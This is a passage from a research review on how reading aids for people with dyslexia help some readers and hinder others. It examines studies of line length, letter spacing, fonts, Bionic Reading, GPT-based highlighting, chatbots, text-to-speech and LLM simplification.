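Students were grouped by similarities in the variables the model relied on for them, which gave two subgroups of responders, with 48 and 17 students, and four of non-responders, with 27, 18, 15 and 7. Students in the same subgroup therefore don't necessarily have similar reading skills. The larger responder subgroup did start with better reading, spelling and memory for digits than the smaller one. The four non-responder subgroups had very similar reading and spelling scores, but differed more in vocabulary, memory and how much early help they had received.

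Another sample might not produce the same six subgroups, for several reasons. The clustering method, K-means, divides any data into as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the people are spread evenly. Tan and Ali chose the number with an index that compares the spread within groups to the distance between them, and checked the result by eye. The index needs at least two groups to compare, so it couldn't have shown that there were no subgroups. Tan and Ali also don't describe repeating the clustering on random portions of the sample to see whether the same people end up together, which is a common safeguard. The smallest subgroup has only seven students, so moving two of them could change its profile considerably.

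The model was only moderately accurate, with an F1 score of 0.72 on students it had not seen in training (F1 combines the share of responders a model finds with how often its predictions of response are correct, and 1 is perfect). One of its most influential variables was the length of the mother's pregnancy. Longer pregnancies pushed the prediction towards non-response, but the average length differed by about a day between the largest responder subgroup (39.84 weeks) and the largest non-responder subgroup (40 weeks).

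Tan and Ali also retested 41 students an average of 68.2 months after their teaching ended. They excluded two subgroups with one student each, leaving 39. The table gives the mean change in standard scores, which compare a student with others of the same age.

| Subgroup, as Tan and Ali named it | Students | Word reading during teaching | Word reading afterwards | Comprehension afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
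| High Baseline Responders | 19 | +9.1 | +0.4 | −11.6 |
| Total Regression Non-Responders | 13 | −8.1 | −1.8 | −13.5 |
| Self-Taught Non-Responders | 3 | −9.0 | +3.0 | −2.7 |
| Phonics-Receptive Non-Responders | 4 | −7.5 | +9.0 | −9.5 |

The changes during teaching do not confirm the subgroups, because gains over that period determined who was a responder. The later changes are a fairer test. They differ between subgroups, but one row covers only three people and another only four. The retested students had also received 71.71 months of teaching on average, more than twice as much as the full sample, so they may not be typical of it.

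The falling scores also do not show that teaching harmed anyone. A student's standard score drops if they improve more slowly than their classmates, even if they read more words than before. Every student in the analysis was taught, so the effect of teaching on each non-responder is unknown and could include harm. The results concern years of lessons, not a change to the text on a page.

### Writing systems and second languages

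Decoding is harder in English and French than in Greek and Polish because letters correspond to sounds less consistently. Chalmpe and Vlachos suggest this as one reason they found no group with purely phonological problems, though they also acknowledge that they used few phonological tests. The Polish figure of 51% with a phonological deficit, compared with 92.1% in the larger French study, is consistent with this explanation. But the figure in the smaller French study was 49%, so language can't be the only reason estimates differ.

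Slow reading and inaccurate reading may have different origins. Gott, Cohen-Mimran and Share (2026), in *Rate-disabled versus accuracy-disabled subtypes of dyslexia*, tested Hebrew-speaking children before they learned to read. One group was weak in awareness of speech sounds and word parts, such as prefixes, but named things at a normal speed. Another was weak only in naming speed.

Profiles can also change with age. In *Increased deficit of visual attention span with development in Chinese children*, only the older children with dyslexia did worse than their classmates on a visual attention span task. So a tool's designers can't assume that a profile common among English-speaking adults is equally common among children who read Chinese.

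Bilingual readers' results can depend on the language of the test. In *Predicting Risk for Reading Difficulty among Spanish-English Speaking Students*, Baker and colleagues studied bilingual children in their first two years of school. Early reading tests in Spanish predicted how well the children would understand written English, but tests in English did not predict how well they would understand written Spanish. A bilingual reader's English scores may therefore be a poor guide to whether they need support with a Spanish text.

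### Attention and language disorders

People with dyslexia often also have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), difficulty with arithmetic, or developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with spoken language. According to multiple-deficit accounts, these conditions occur together because the same genetic or cognitive weakness can contribute to more than one of them.

Researchers who study profiles tend to exclude people who have another condition as well, because they want to know which weaknesses belong to dyslexia itself. The teams of Zoubrinetzky, Saksida, Dębska and Chalmpe all excluded children with ADHD or its symptoms, and most also excluded children with a language disorder. That makes sense for finding causes, but it leaves samples that are less varied than the population that uses a reading app. A trial that recruits in the same way could miss people for whom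 a tool works differently.

Weak spoken language is especially relevant to reading support. In the Polish study of adults, 43 of the 80 weak readers had below-average language and listening comprehension but nearly normal decoding. Having a text read aloud would not, by itself, explain its words to them. Someone with good spoken language and poor decoding could need the text read aloud but not explained.

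Working memory may also depend on a person's other diagnoses. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?* divided university students with learning disorders into two cognitive profiles, one with weaker working memory. Students with several learning disorders were more common in that profile, while those whose main difficulty was reading were more often in the stronger one. But both profiles included students from across the diagnostic categories.

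### What to measure before testing a tool

Researchers can't give every participant 18 tests, so they should choose tests based on what the tool changes. Word-reading accuracy and speed are worth measuring separately in any trial, since a person can have trouble with only one. Phoneme decoding is also worth measuring, and researchers who want to know why someone decodes poorly can add a short spoken task. Naming speed may be especially useful within a group of people with dyslexia. Dębska and colleagues found that it predicted reading at all levels of ability, whereas phonological scores did not distinguish among the weakest readers, perhaps because the tests were too coarse at that level.

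It makes sense for researchers testing a change of layout to also measure visual attention span, whatever its role in causing dyslexia. Listening comprehension, vocabulary and working memory are more relevant when the text is rewritten or read aloud. Researchers should also record attention and language disorders instead of excluding everyone who has them, and should test bilingual people in the language of the text.

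Researchers need to take these measurements before anyone uses the tool, so that the tool can't affect them. They also need a larger trial. If 132 participants fell into groups as uneven as Tan and Ali's, the smallest would have seven people, too few to tell a real loss from chance. Treating each trait as a continuous score reduces this problem because every participant then contributes to the estimate.

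A diagnosis of dyslexia is still useful for finding people who are likely to need support. But if researchers recorded only the diagnosis in a trial, they would put a child who can take in just two or three letters at a glance in the same category as one who sees the whole word but can't separate its sounds.

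## Page layout: short lines that help some readers and hinder others

In the e-reader experiment by Schneps and colleagues, visual attention span predicted which students understood more on a small screen and which understood more on paper. The average effect was close to zero because the gains and losses cancelled. A change of layout alone produced this unusually clear crossover interaction.

### Paper compared with a small screen

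The 103 students took a standard comprehension test with the passages on paper and again with them on an iPod Touch, which is the size of a small phone. Lines held about 14 words on paper and about 3.4 on the device, where students scrolled with a finger. They had already practised on it for at least 300 minutes, so it was no longer a novelty. In both conditions they had 35 minutes to answer 48 multiple-choice questions on paper and could look back at the passages. They completed both conditions twice, first with middle-school passages and then with harder high-school ones.

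On average, students scored 0.32 points lower with the device. If the device made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time (p = 0.45). Average reading speed hardly differed either.

Schneps and colleagues then let the effect of the device vary with visual attention span, and this interaction was significant (p = 0.011). The fitted gain from the device, in points, was:

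gain = 4.92 − 1.59 × span

The gain falls by 1.59 points for each extra letter a student could name at a glance, so it reaches zero at about 3.1 letters (4.92 ÷ 1.59). The intervals below are approximate and based on the published standard errors.

| Visual attention span | Fitted gain from the device | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | +1.7 points | 0.0 to +3.5 |
| 3 letters | +0.2 points | −0.7 to +1.0 |
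| 4 letters | −1.4 points | −2.6 to −0.3 |

The evidence for a loss at four letters is slightly stronger than the evidence for a gain at two, but Schneps and colleagues emphasise the gain. They calculate that 32.4% of the students had spans below the crossing point and could expect to benefit. The same line predicts that the other two-thirds would do worse on the device, though only slightly if their spans were just above that point. A loss of 1.4 points is also modest, about 3% of the questions.

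The effect on reading speed also reversed, but it depended on phoneme decoding (p = 0.045). Students with a decoding score below 77.8 (100 is average for a person's age) read faster on the device, and those above it read faster on paper. The published figures imply that the weakest decoder read about 14 words per minute faster on the device and the strongest about 18 slower, compared with an overall mean of 144. A student with a short span and good decoding might therefore understand more on the device but read more slowly.

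### How much the result can support

The experiment gives direct evidence of a loss among students with longer spans. But that evidence comes from a line fitted to everyone's scores, not from a count of individuals, so it doesn't show what fraction were harmed.

Schneps and colleagues also tested every possible interaction between their predictors and kept the significant ones. This raises the risk of a false positive, especially for the speed result, which only just reached significance. Nearly all the students attended one specialist school, where they had received an average of 3.84 years of intensive teaching, so the crossing point could be different for other students.

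The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of line length. The device also had larger type and grey letters on a black background, and students had to scroll. They held it in their hands, whereas the paper usually lay on a table. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gains or the losses. For instance, students may find it harder to look back for an answer when they can see only a few words at a time.

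The average would also change with the mix of readers. In a school where the mean span was 2.5 letters, the same line would predict an average gain of 0.9 points, but students with a span of four letters would still lose 1.4 points.

### Crowding and attention

Schneps and colleagues propose an explanation based on crowding, the difficulty of recognising a letter or other object when similar ones surround it. Crowding gets worse further from where a person is looking, so a reader can clearly identify only the letters near that point. Pombo, Kim and Pelli (2025) report in *Crowding predicts reading speed and comfort across fonts and participants* that the strength of crowding varies more than two-fold between people. Several studies have found stronger crowding in people with dyslexia. However, *Adults with Dyslexia Demonstrate Large Effects of Crowding* notes that most of these studies used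 letters or similar shapes, which people with dyslexia may find hard for other reasons.

To read efficiently, a person must move their attention along the line together with their eyes. Schneps and colleagues suggest that in some people with dyslexia, attention is slow to leave the previous word. That word is now to the left, where crowding makes it hard to recognise, so the reader becomes confused and looks back. When a line has only two or three words, there is often nothing to the left to cause confusion. Skilled readers don't have this problem and can read long lines efficiently, so the extra scrolling that short lines require is probably just a drawback for them.

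Schneps and colleagues describe this account as speculative, and the test of visual attention span only partly fits it. The letters in the test are far apart, so crowding should have little effect on the score. Naming the letters afterwards also takes working memory, so a low score could reflect weak memory instead of an attention problem.

### The earlier eye-tracking study

Better evidence on line length comes from the eye-tracking study that Schneps and colleagues published a month earlier. In it, 27 students, all but one from the same school, read passages on an iPad with about 11.6 words per line and on an iPod with about 2.2. Letter size and line spacing were the same on both. Students read 150 words per minute with short lines and 118 with long ones, the 27% gain mentioned earlier.

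With short lines, backward eye movements along the line fell from 48 to 21 per passage. If students had been looking back because they had lost the meaning, they should have looked up at earlier lines more often, but upward movements rose only from 7 to 9. Something close to the word being read therefore seems to cause the backward movements, as the crowding account predicts.

Differences in method may explain why the average gain did not reappear in the paper comparison. The eye-tracking study left out the words at the start and end of each page when calculating speed, and a technician turned the pages, so the result excludes most of the time spent handling a small screen. In the later experiment, students scrolled for themselves while researchers timed their reading with a stopwatch.

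The finding that short lines did not reduce comprehension is also less certain than it seems. Students described what they remembered, and the researchers rated each description from 0 to 3. More than 90% of the ratings were 3, so this measure could easily have missed a loss as large as the one later found with the 48-question test.

The two studies also differ on who benefits most. In the eye-tracking study, short lines gave the largest speed gains to students who were better at sight-word reading. The fitted gain rises from about 19 words per minute at the lowest sight-word score in the sample to about 51 at the highest, so the gains are unequal but no group loses speed. In the later experiment, students who were weak at sight-word reading had the advantage on the device, though only with the easier passages.

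Holding the device, rather than short lines, may explain part of the crossover in the later experiment. In the eye-tracking study, students with long spans made more stray eye movements when they held the device, and those with short spans made fewer. The effect reversed at a span of about 2.9 letters, close to the crossing point for comprehension. Holding the device had no clear effect on speed, but the later experiment can't separate its effects from those of short lines.

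### Wider letter spacing

In the eye-tracking study, Schneps and colleagues tested whether adding 29% more space between letters would help by reducing crowding. Students slowed from 139 to 129 words per minute on average. The fitted loss was about 20 words per minute for students with a span of two letters, who might be expected to need the extra space most, but under 3 for those with a span of four.

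With wider spacing, however, the estimated chance of recalling a passage well rose from 85.4% to 97.7% among students with lower scores on a general reading test. Stronger readers had about a 99% chance with either spacing. A developer would therefore adopt the wider spacing based on recall alone but reject it based on speed alone.

Joo, White and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing text for an individual's visual system*, measured crowding directly. They showed adults a circle with a gap, surrounded by other circles, and found how far away the surrounding circles had to be before each person could tell whether the gap was at the top or the bottom. This test uses no letters, so poor reading should not affect the score. The 38 people in the analysis, most of whom reported dyslexia or reading difficulties, then read aloud lists of 40 words with normal or wider spacing.

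With wider spacing, the half of the sample with stronger crowding finished a list of invented words 1.76 seconds faster. The other half took 0.12 seconds longer, a negligible difference on lists that took about 50 seconds. The gains were again unequal, with no sign that wider spacing harmed either half. One analysis put the average gain over the whole sample at 0.49 seconds (95% interval −0.23 to 1.29), so the average alone did not show a clear benefit. Lists of common real words showed no clear benefit, so the gain may be limited to unfamiliar words.

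These results conflict less than they seem to. Joo and colleagues also tripled the spaces between words and put an empty line between lines of text, whereas Schneps and colleagues changed only the letter spacing. Participants also read lists aloud in one study and passages silently in the other. A person can also have strong crowding without having a short visual attention span.

Among people without reading difficulties, wider letter spacing can slow the fastest readers most. In *Wider Letter-Spacing Facilitates Word Processing but Impairs Reading Rates of Fast Readers* (2020), Korinth, Gerstenberger and Fiebach had 24 German university students read 14 short newspaper articles, half with wider letter spacing. The wider spacing reduced average speed from 210 to 200 words per minute, with no significant change in comprehension. The students spent less time on each fixation but needed more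 fixations. One very fast reader slowed from 347 to 320 words per minute, while a few others sped up slightly.

The link between a student's normal speed and their slowdown was strong (a correlation of −0.62), but the method probably exaggerates it. A student who by chance read faster than usual in the normal condition would seem both a faster reader and more slowed down. Korinth and colleagues measured crowding with two separate tests, and neither predicted who would gain or lose. Crowding may therefore help predict how people who struggle with reading respond to spacing, but not how people who read well respond.

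Smaller changes in spacing can have the opposite average effect. *Subtle Increases in Interletter Spacing Facilitate the Encoding of Words* reports that slightly wider spacing made typical readers a little faster on average, but only two-thirds of the participants showed the advantage. The other third were not necessarily harmed, since their results may reflect only ordinary variation from one reading to the next.

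### Fonts made for dyslexia

Fonts sold for dyslexia often have unusual letter shapes, and some also have wider spacing. *The effect of a specialized dyslexia font, OpenDyslexic, on reading rate* (Wery and Diliberto, 2016) compared OpenDyslexic with Arial and Times New Roman by switching each child repeatedly between the fonts, much as in an n-of-1 trial. It found no improvement in speed or accuracy for any individual student or for the group, whether the children were naming letters, reading words or reading nonsense words. None of the children said they preferred OpenDyslexic. *Dyslexie font does not benefit reading in children with or without dyslexia* reports an experiment on another font with a similar result.

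Results for a third font, EasyReading, were positive. According to *Dyslexia and Fonts*, 54 children with dyslexia read 1.58 syllables per second in EasyReading and 1.42 in Times New Roman. For 426 children without dyslexia, the rates were 2.16 and 1.96. Both groups read about 10% faster in EasyReading and made fewer errors, so a dyslexia diagnosis did not predict who benefited. It is unclear whether the letter shapes caused the gain.

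### Bolded word beginnings

Bionic Reading is a commercial tool that prints the first few letters of words in bold, supposedly so that the eyes can land there and the brain fill in the rest. Beelders (2025), in *Guiding the Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of 53 adults who considered themselves fluent readers of English. They read at 131 words per minute both with and without the bold letters. Their eyes did not settle on the bold part of the word, so the tool did not appear to work as its makers intended.

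*No, Bionic Reading does not work* (Snell, 2024) also found no significant difference in reading time. Its experiment is more informative about variation between readers because each of the 32 participants read 50 short passages in each format, according to Beelders. Snell also analysed slow and fast readers separately and found no difference in either group. A gain for slow readers is therefore less likely to have cancelled out a loss for fast ones, although splitting readers by speed could miss effects linked to another trait.

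A small Italian study had a more positive result for students with reading disorders. Vascelli, Cavallini and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Bionic Reading® on Reading Skills in Individuals*, asked 20 such students, aged 10 to 18, to read one passage aloud in each format. Their average rose from 556 to 606 correctly read letters per minute, but individual changes ranged from a loss of 70 to a gain of 199. Six students without a diagnosis slowed by an average of 57 letters per minute, but one of them slowed by 300, and the other five by an average of about 9.

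Vascelli and colleagues had each student read just one passage of 250 to 400 characters in each format, so the results are uncertain evidence of a gain for students with reading disorders, a loss for other students and harm to a few people in each group. At the average speed, a student would read a 325-letter passage in about 35 seconds. A single five-second hesitation would lower that student's rate by about 69 letters per minute, almost as much as the largest loss among the students with reading disorders.

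## Added highlights, pictures, speech and AI questions

Bionic Reading bolds the start of every word, whatever the word means. A language model can instead highlight the most important sentences, match pictures to keywords or ask the reader questions about the passage. These cues leave the original words unchanged but give people more to look at, listen to or answer.

### How a cue can cost attention

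A highlight can save a reader effort by showing them where the main point is, but noticing it and working out why it is there also take some effort. A reader who would have found the main point anyway does this extra work and saves none, so the effect on that reader can be negative even when the highlight is accurate.

Educational psychologists describe two problems of this kind, both caused by the limits of working memory. Split attention occurs when someone has to combine two sources that make little sense separately, such as a diagram and a key printed on another page. They must hold part of one in mind while they search the other. Redundancy occurs when a second source repeats the first, as when a voice reads out the words on a screen. People still process both, even though there is nothing to combine. Researchers don't fully agree on why redundancy does harm. Trypke, Stebner and Wirth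 (2023), in *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, reviewed 63 studies and found two explanations in use. The harm may come from the repeated content itself, or from combinations of sources that overload working memory, which may handle words and images separately.

Whether a cue is redundant depends on the reader. A picture of a pyramid adds little for someone who has just read the word "pyramid", but it may be the only clue for someone who couldn't read it. In *The expertise reversal effect*, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) gave that name to a pattern in teaching research in which methods that help inexperienced learners lose their benefit, or even do harm, as learners gain experience. When the methods harm more experienced learners, the pattern is called a crossover interaction.

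The pattern seems fairly reliable. A meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, summarised in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, covered 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little about a subject learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with a lot of support than with little. Those who already knew a lot learned about 0.43 standard deviations less with a lot of support. *The Expertise Reversal Effect: Cognitive Load and Motivational Explanations* replicated the pattern with 104 students who were all new to the topic. The researchers randomly chose which students to make more expert through earlier instruction, so other traits that experts tend to have can't explain the difference in response.

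But these studies mostly concern knowledge of a subject, not reading skill. Someone with dyslexia may be an expert on a page's topic and still decode the text slowly. For that reader, an added explanation would be redundant, but hearing the page read aloud might help a lot. The theory gives a reason to expect losses from added cues, but developers can't use it to predict which readers will have them.

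### Key passages marked by GPT-4

In *Let AI Read First*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested LARF, a tool that uses GPT-4 to mark up a text without changing its words. It bolds dates, numbers, places and names, highlights phrases that sum up a paragraph, and underlines anything unusual.

The researchers recruited 150 adults online who had been diagnosed with dyslexia, were going through diagnosis or strongly suspected they had it. They randomly assigned each person to read a 338-word passage about an Egyptian pyramid as plain text, with Bionic Reading or with LARF. Two people failed an attention check, which left 51, 49 and 48 in the three groups.

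| Outcome | Plain text | Bionic Reading | LARF | p-value across the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 117.6 seconds | 122.6 seconds | 118.3 seconds | 0.853 |
| Recall questions, out of 6 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.71 | 0.739 |
| Details written from memory, out of 10 | 5.51 | 4.96 | 5.87 | 0.034 |
| Picked both correct statements from six | 64.7% | 67.3% | 72.9% | not reported |

The three groups differed significantly only in the details they wrote from memory, and that test compared all three at once. The widest gap was between LARF and Bionic Reading. The LARF group scored 0.36 points higher than the plain-text group, where individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3, and Zhao and colleagues report no separate test of that difference. The LARF group also scored 8.2 percentage points higher in comprehension. With groups this small, an approximate 95% interval for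 that difference runs from −10 to +26 points, so the trial doesn't establish that LARF improved comprehension.

Later writers have been less careful. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* cites LARF as evidence that AI processing "meaningfully improves comprehension outcomes" for readers with dyslexia, and gives this as a direct motivation for its system.

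The memory tests also covered some of the details that GPT-4 was told to emphasize. Its instructions were to bold names and places, and one recall question asked which king the passage was about while another asked where the pyramid stands. The scoring guide for the written details also gave credit for correct names, times and data. If the highlighting drew attention away from the rest of the page, these tests could easily have missed it. A fourth group reading text with random highlighting would have shown whether GPT-4's choices mattered, but Zhao and colleagues decided against one because they expected any placebo effect to be minimal.

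### Whether LARF made anyone worse

Each person in the LARF trial read only one version, so the effect of LARF on any individual can't be measured. Of the 48 people who read with LARF, 13 failed to pick both correct statements, and nobody can tell which of them would have succeeded with plain text.

The bounds on the fraction harmed are therefore wide. LARF could have led between 0% and 27% of readers to give a wrong answer where they would otherwise have given a correct one, even before allowing for chance differences between the groups. These bounds are compatible with harm but don't show that any occurred.

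Scoring the same question more leniently gives a tighter limit. All 48 people in the LARF group picked at least one of the two correct statements, compared with 92% of those who read plain text, so LARF cannot have stopped any of the 48 from doing so. But this is a weak test, because a person who chose two of the six statements at random would get at least one right 60% of the time.

The spread of recall scores is one hint that people responded differently to LARF. If LARF had raised everyone's score by the same amount, the spread would not have changed. But the standard deviation was 1.20 with LARF and 1.74 with plain text, a difference that chance would not often produce. The people who remember least may have gained the most. Those who remember most may have lost something or stayed the same, and the spread fits either possibility. The hint is weak because the scores for written details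 showed no similar change.

After seeing the main results, Zhao and colleagues also analysed severity. Participants had rated six kinds of difficulty, such as trouble with decoding or memory, from 1 to 7. For each difficulty, the researchers labelled people "severe" if they were more than one standard deviation above the mean and "mild" if they were more than one below. LARF helped the severe group more, and the mild group showed no improvement in written details. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, each group had only about eight people per condition. The result fits the idea that a cue becomes redundant for better readers, but it doesn't show that LARF made either group worse on average. Some people with mild difficulties could still have done worse, since gains and losses can average to zero.

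On a seven-point scale, participants were more willing to recommend LARF's marks (4.42) than Bionic Reading's (3.18). These ratings are weak evidence about harm, because people often misjudge what helps them understand. In *Learners misperceive the benefits of redundant text in multimedia learning*, Fenesi and Kim (2014) point to consistent findings that learners often prefer designs that impair their comprehension.

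### Pictograms and keyword labels

Unlike the LARF trial, the pilot study in *Tailoring AI-Driven Reading Scaffolds to the Distinct Needs of Neurodiverse Learners* tested each child both with and without the added cues. It involved 14 children aged 9 to 11 at a rehabilitation centre in Rome. Nine had a specific learning disorder, a category that includes dyslexia. The others had different diagnoses, and many children had more than one.

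Each child read four passages from a standard Italian reading test, each in a different version:

- plain text;
- text split into separate sentences;
- split text with pictograms, which software chose by picking out keywords and matching them to a picture library;
- split text with pictograms and a keyword label under each one.

After each passage, the child answered 10 to 14 multiple-choice questions. The researchers varied which passage went with which version.

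The five children with a language disorder scored lower overall but improved when the text was split and again when it had pictograms. Their gains shrank when the pictograms had labels, which may have been redundant because they repeated words already in the sentence. The three children with an emotional disorder, such as severe anxiety, did well with plain and split text, but their scores fell when pictograms were added. The researchers suggest that pictograms help children who struggle with words understand the text, while other children have to use attention to coordinate the pictures and text.

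A fall in the scores of children who read both versions is more direct evidence of a loss than anything in the LARF trial, but it is very fragile. One of the three children with an emotional disorder also had a language disorder and is counted in both groups. A single question could change a child's score by 7 to 10 percentage points. Each child read each version only once, with a different passage each time, so a hard passage could make a cue look harmful.

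The statistical analysis makes the results look firmer than they are. The researchers report 48 error degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information for judging how much scores vary by chance. Fourteen children with four scores each give 56 scores, and subtracting the eight averages the analysis estimates (two groups of children times four versions) leaves 48. That number would be right if 56 different children had each read one passage. But a child who reads well will tend to score well on all four passages, so each child's four scores are not independent. The usual analysis for this design has 12 error degrees of freedom for comparing groups of children and 36 for comparing versions.

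The evidence that the groups differed in overall score is therefore overstated. The more interesting finding, that they responded differently to the cues, has two further problems. The first is the measure. The clearest differences came from "relative gain", the change from the previous version divided by the score on that version. If one child goes from 40% to 60% and another from 60% to 40%, their relative gains are +50% and −33%, which average to a gain of 8% even though their average score is unchanged. When the researchers measured gains from plain text instead, the difference for language disorder was no longer significant (p = 0.080), and they report no such difference for emotional disorder.

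The analysis also seems to include too many gains. Each child has only three, because there is no version before plain text, but the reported degrees of freedom imply four. The most likely explanation is that every child received a gain of zero for plain text. Fourteen identical zeros would make the gains look less variable than they were, which would make a difference between groups look more significant.

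The pilot also tested each diagnosis separately, which makes a chance pattern more likely. The paper presents the pilot as exploratory and doesn't claim to estimate effects in any wider population. The results are a good reason to test pictograms in a larger trial, but they don't establish that pictograms harm children with emotional disorders.

### Text read aloud

Reading aloud is the most thoroughly studied of these cues. Wood and Moxley (2018), in *Does Use of Text-to-Speech and Related Read-Aloud Tools Improve Reading Comprehension*, combined 22 studies of people with reading disabilities and found an average gain in comprehension of 0.35 standard deviations. Studies that divided readers by diagnosis have produced conflicting results on whether people with dyslexia benefit most, even though speech does the decoding for the reader.

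In *Impact of text-to-speech features on the reading comprehension of children* (2023), children aged 8 to 12 with reading difficulties understood more with text-to-speech than when they read silently. Those with dyslexia alone gained significantly more than those who also had a language impairment. This makes sense if the second group's difficulty is partly in understanding what words mean, because hearing a word read aloud doesn't explain its meaning.

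In *The effects of text to speech on reading comprehension*, Jian (2026) found that text-to-speech improved comprehension for junior high school students with ADHD and reading difficulties. Students with dyslexia read faster and with less effort, but their comprehension did not improve. Typical readers' comprehension did not improve either, and Jian describes the speech as disrupting their natural reading patterns. Changed eye movements may be a drawback, but they do not necessarily mean that students understood less.

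Both studies found unequal gains, and neither found a group that understood less with speech. There is clearer evidence that speech can make reading take longer. Knoop-van Campen, ter Doest and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of audio-support on strategy, time, and performance on reading comprehension*, gave Dutch students aged about 13 six short texts, half of them with a recorded voice. The analysis covered 18 students with dyslexia and 17 without.

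Both groups took longer with the voice. For students with dyslexia, the average time to find examples in the text for an open question rose from 2.23 to 3.14 minutes, or about 41%. Their average time to fill the gaps in a summary of the whole text rose only from 2.38 to 2.54 minutes. Comprehension didn't change significantly in either group, but average scores on two of the three kinds of task were around 90% with or without the voice, which left little room for improvement.

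Eye tracking suggests why the open questions took so much longer with audio. The answer was in one paragraph, and students concentrated on part of the text when they read without audio. When they had audio, they spread their attention more evenly over the page, probably because the recording played from beginning to end. They could pause it or skip ahead, but more than 72% never used the controls. Adults may do something similar. *Impact of audio on navigation strategies in children and adults with dyslexia* (Knoop-van Campen, Segers and Verhoeven, 2022) found that adults moved back and forth through a lesson when it had only text, but mostly went straight through when it had audio. This problem came from the pace and order of reading, so it could affect even someone with plenty of working memory.

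Age also seems to matter. Knoop-van Campen and colleagues cite their earlier findings that audio made primary school children with dyslexia faster but lowered comprehension among university students with and without dyslexia. They suggest that speech stops saving time once someone reads faster than the voice talks, which in their studies happened between the ages of about 11 and 13. A read-aloud tool that helps a 10-year-old could therefore slow the same child down at 13.

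The Dutch study gives good evidence that the voice slowed reading on average, because each student read both with and without it and the effect was large compared with chance variation (p < 0.001). The slowdown showed up in the average, so gains elsewhere didn't hide it, but a developer who measured only comprehension could miss it. The published averages don't show how many students slowed down.

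### A chatbot that asks questions

*Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments in which people read both with and without AI help. The analysis included 195 people aged 18 to 22 in the United States. Each person read five passages from the ACT, a college admissions test, and then answered ten questions about each without being able to look back. They had no tool for one passage and a different GPT-4 tool for each of the other four.

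The Socratic chatbot appeared beside the passage and asked the reader questions about it. A tutor chatbot answered the reader's questions. An outline tool sorted the passage under headings that readers could open and close, and a summary tool replaced the passage with a shorter version.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that the tools would help weaker readers and hurt stronger ones. They grouped people by their score on the passage without a tool, then checked the result by grouping them by past SAT or ACT scores. The table shows average scores on the questions.

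| Readers | No tool | Socratic chatbot | Tutor chatbot | Outline | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the median without a tool (71) | 44.9% | 63.0% | 56.2% | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| At or above the median without a tool (124) | 82.5% | 76.3% | 75.1% | 72.4% | 66.5% |
| Lower SAT or ACT score (71) | 66.2% | 71.7% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 61.5% |
| No SAT or ACT score (53) | 62.1% | 70.2% | 61.7% | 61.9% | 56.8% |
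| Higher SAT or ACT score (71) | 76.5% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 67.6% |

The top two rows seem to show a large crossover. With the Socratic chatbot, weaker readers gained 18 points (0.86 standard deviations) and stronger readers lost 6 (0.33). Both effects were highly significant, as were the gains and losses with the other three tools.

Most of that crossover could be an illusion, because the researchers used the same score to form the groups and to measure the change. Even if the tool had no effect, people who were lucky on the passage without it would tend to score lower on the one with it, and unlucky people would tend to score higher. This is called regression to the mean, and randomizing the order of the passages doesn't prevent it. The letter-spacing study by Korinth and colleagues had a similar problem.

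The tutor chatbot's results show how large the problem may be. People were free to ignore this tool, and the average score for all 195 readers was almost the same with it (68.2%) as without any tool (68.8%). Yet weaker readers appear to gain 11 points from it and stronger readers to lose 7. The stronger readers in this split also dropped 6 points with the Socratic chatbot, but they scored higher with it than with any other tool, so the drop isn't good evidence that its questions hurt them.

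Dividing people by SAT or ACT score avoids the problem because they took those tests years earlier. The gains from the Socratic chatbot are then smaller but still significant, at 0.26 standard deviations for people with lower scores and 0.34 for those who had taken neither test. People with higher scores did 4.4 points worse with the chatbot, but that drop could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the chatbot's effect differed between people with lower and higher scores. The difference is 9.9 points, about two and a half times its standard error by a rough calculation from the published figures.

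The Socratic chatbot probably helps some readers more than others, and it may lower stronger readers' scores. The average score across all readers rose from 68.8% to 71.5%, but if the 4.4-point drop among stronger readers is real, that gain hides harm to a minority. Etkin and colleagues suggest that someone who already understands a passage gains nothing from discussing it and may find the chatbot distracting. The chatbot study provides better evidence than the pictogram pilot because it had 14 times as many participants and tested a prediction made in advance, but it does not establish that the chatbot made any group worse.

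It also provides little evidence about dyslexia. The researchers didn't test for it, and even their weaker readers tended to have SAT scores above the national average. A student with dyslexia might do well on the SAT with extra time and still find a typed conversation exhausting. The researchers would count this student as a strong reader, but the chatbot would hold the student back by adding more to read and spell, not because the student already knew the answers.

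The summary tool provides the strongest evidence of lost comprehension in these experiments. People with higher SAT or ACT scores did 8.9 points worse with it (p = 0.005). Weaker readers seemed to gain 10 points in the first split, but when the researchers split readers by admissions test scores instead, the weaker group lost about 5 points, though that loss was not significant. The average over all readers also fell, from 68.8% to 62.5%, so in this case the loss was clearly visible in the average. Unlike the other three tools, the summary removed some of the information that the questions tested.

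## Rewriting the text: who gains from simplification

Simplification is meant to keep the information that a summary drops, so it should avoid the losses that the summary tool caused. In the largest trial so far, it raised comprehension by about four percentage points on average. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), a study for Google, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues gave 4,563 adults short passages from six subject areas. Some people read the originals, some read versions simplified by Google's Gemini model, and some got both. After each passage they answered two multiple-choice questions, either with the text in view or from memory.

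People who could look back at the text answered correctly 44.3% of the time with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.3). This comparison covers only two of the trial's six groups, roughly 1,500 people. People who answered from memory did worse with both versions, but simplification helped them about as much.

### Where Google's gain came from

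Much of the gain came from biomedical articles from the PubMed database, where accuracy rose by 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6). It rose by 5.5 points in finance, 3.8 in aerospace and computing news, and 3.5 in law. Those four gains average nearly 7 points, so for the overall gain to be only 3.9, accuracy in the other two subjects, biology and literature, must have fallen by about 2 points on average.

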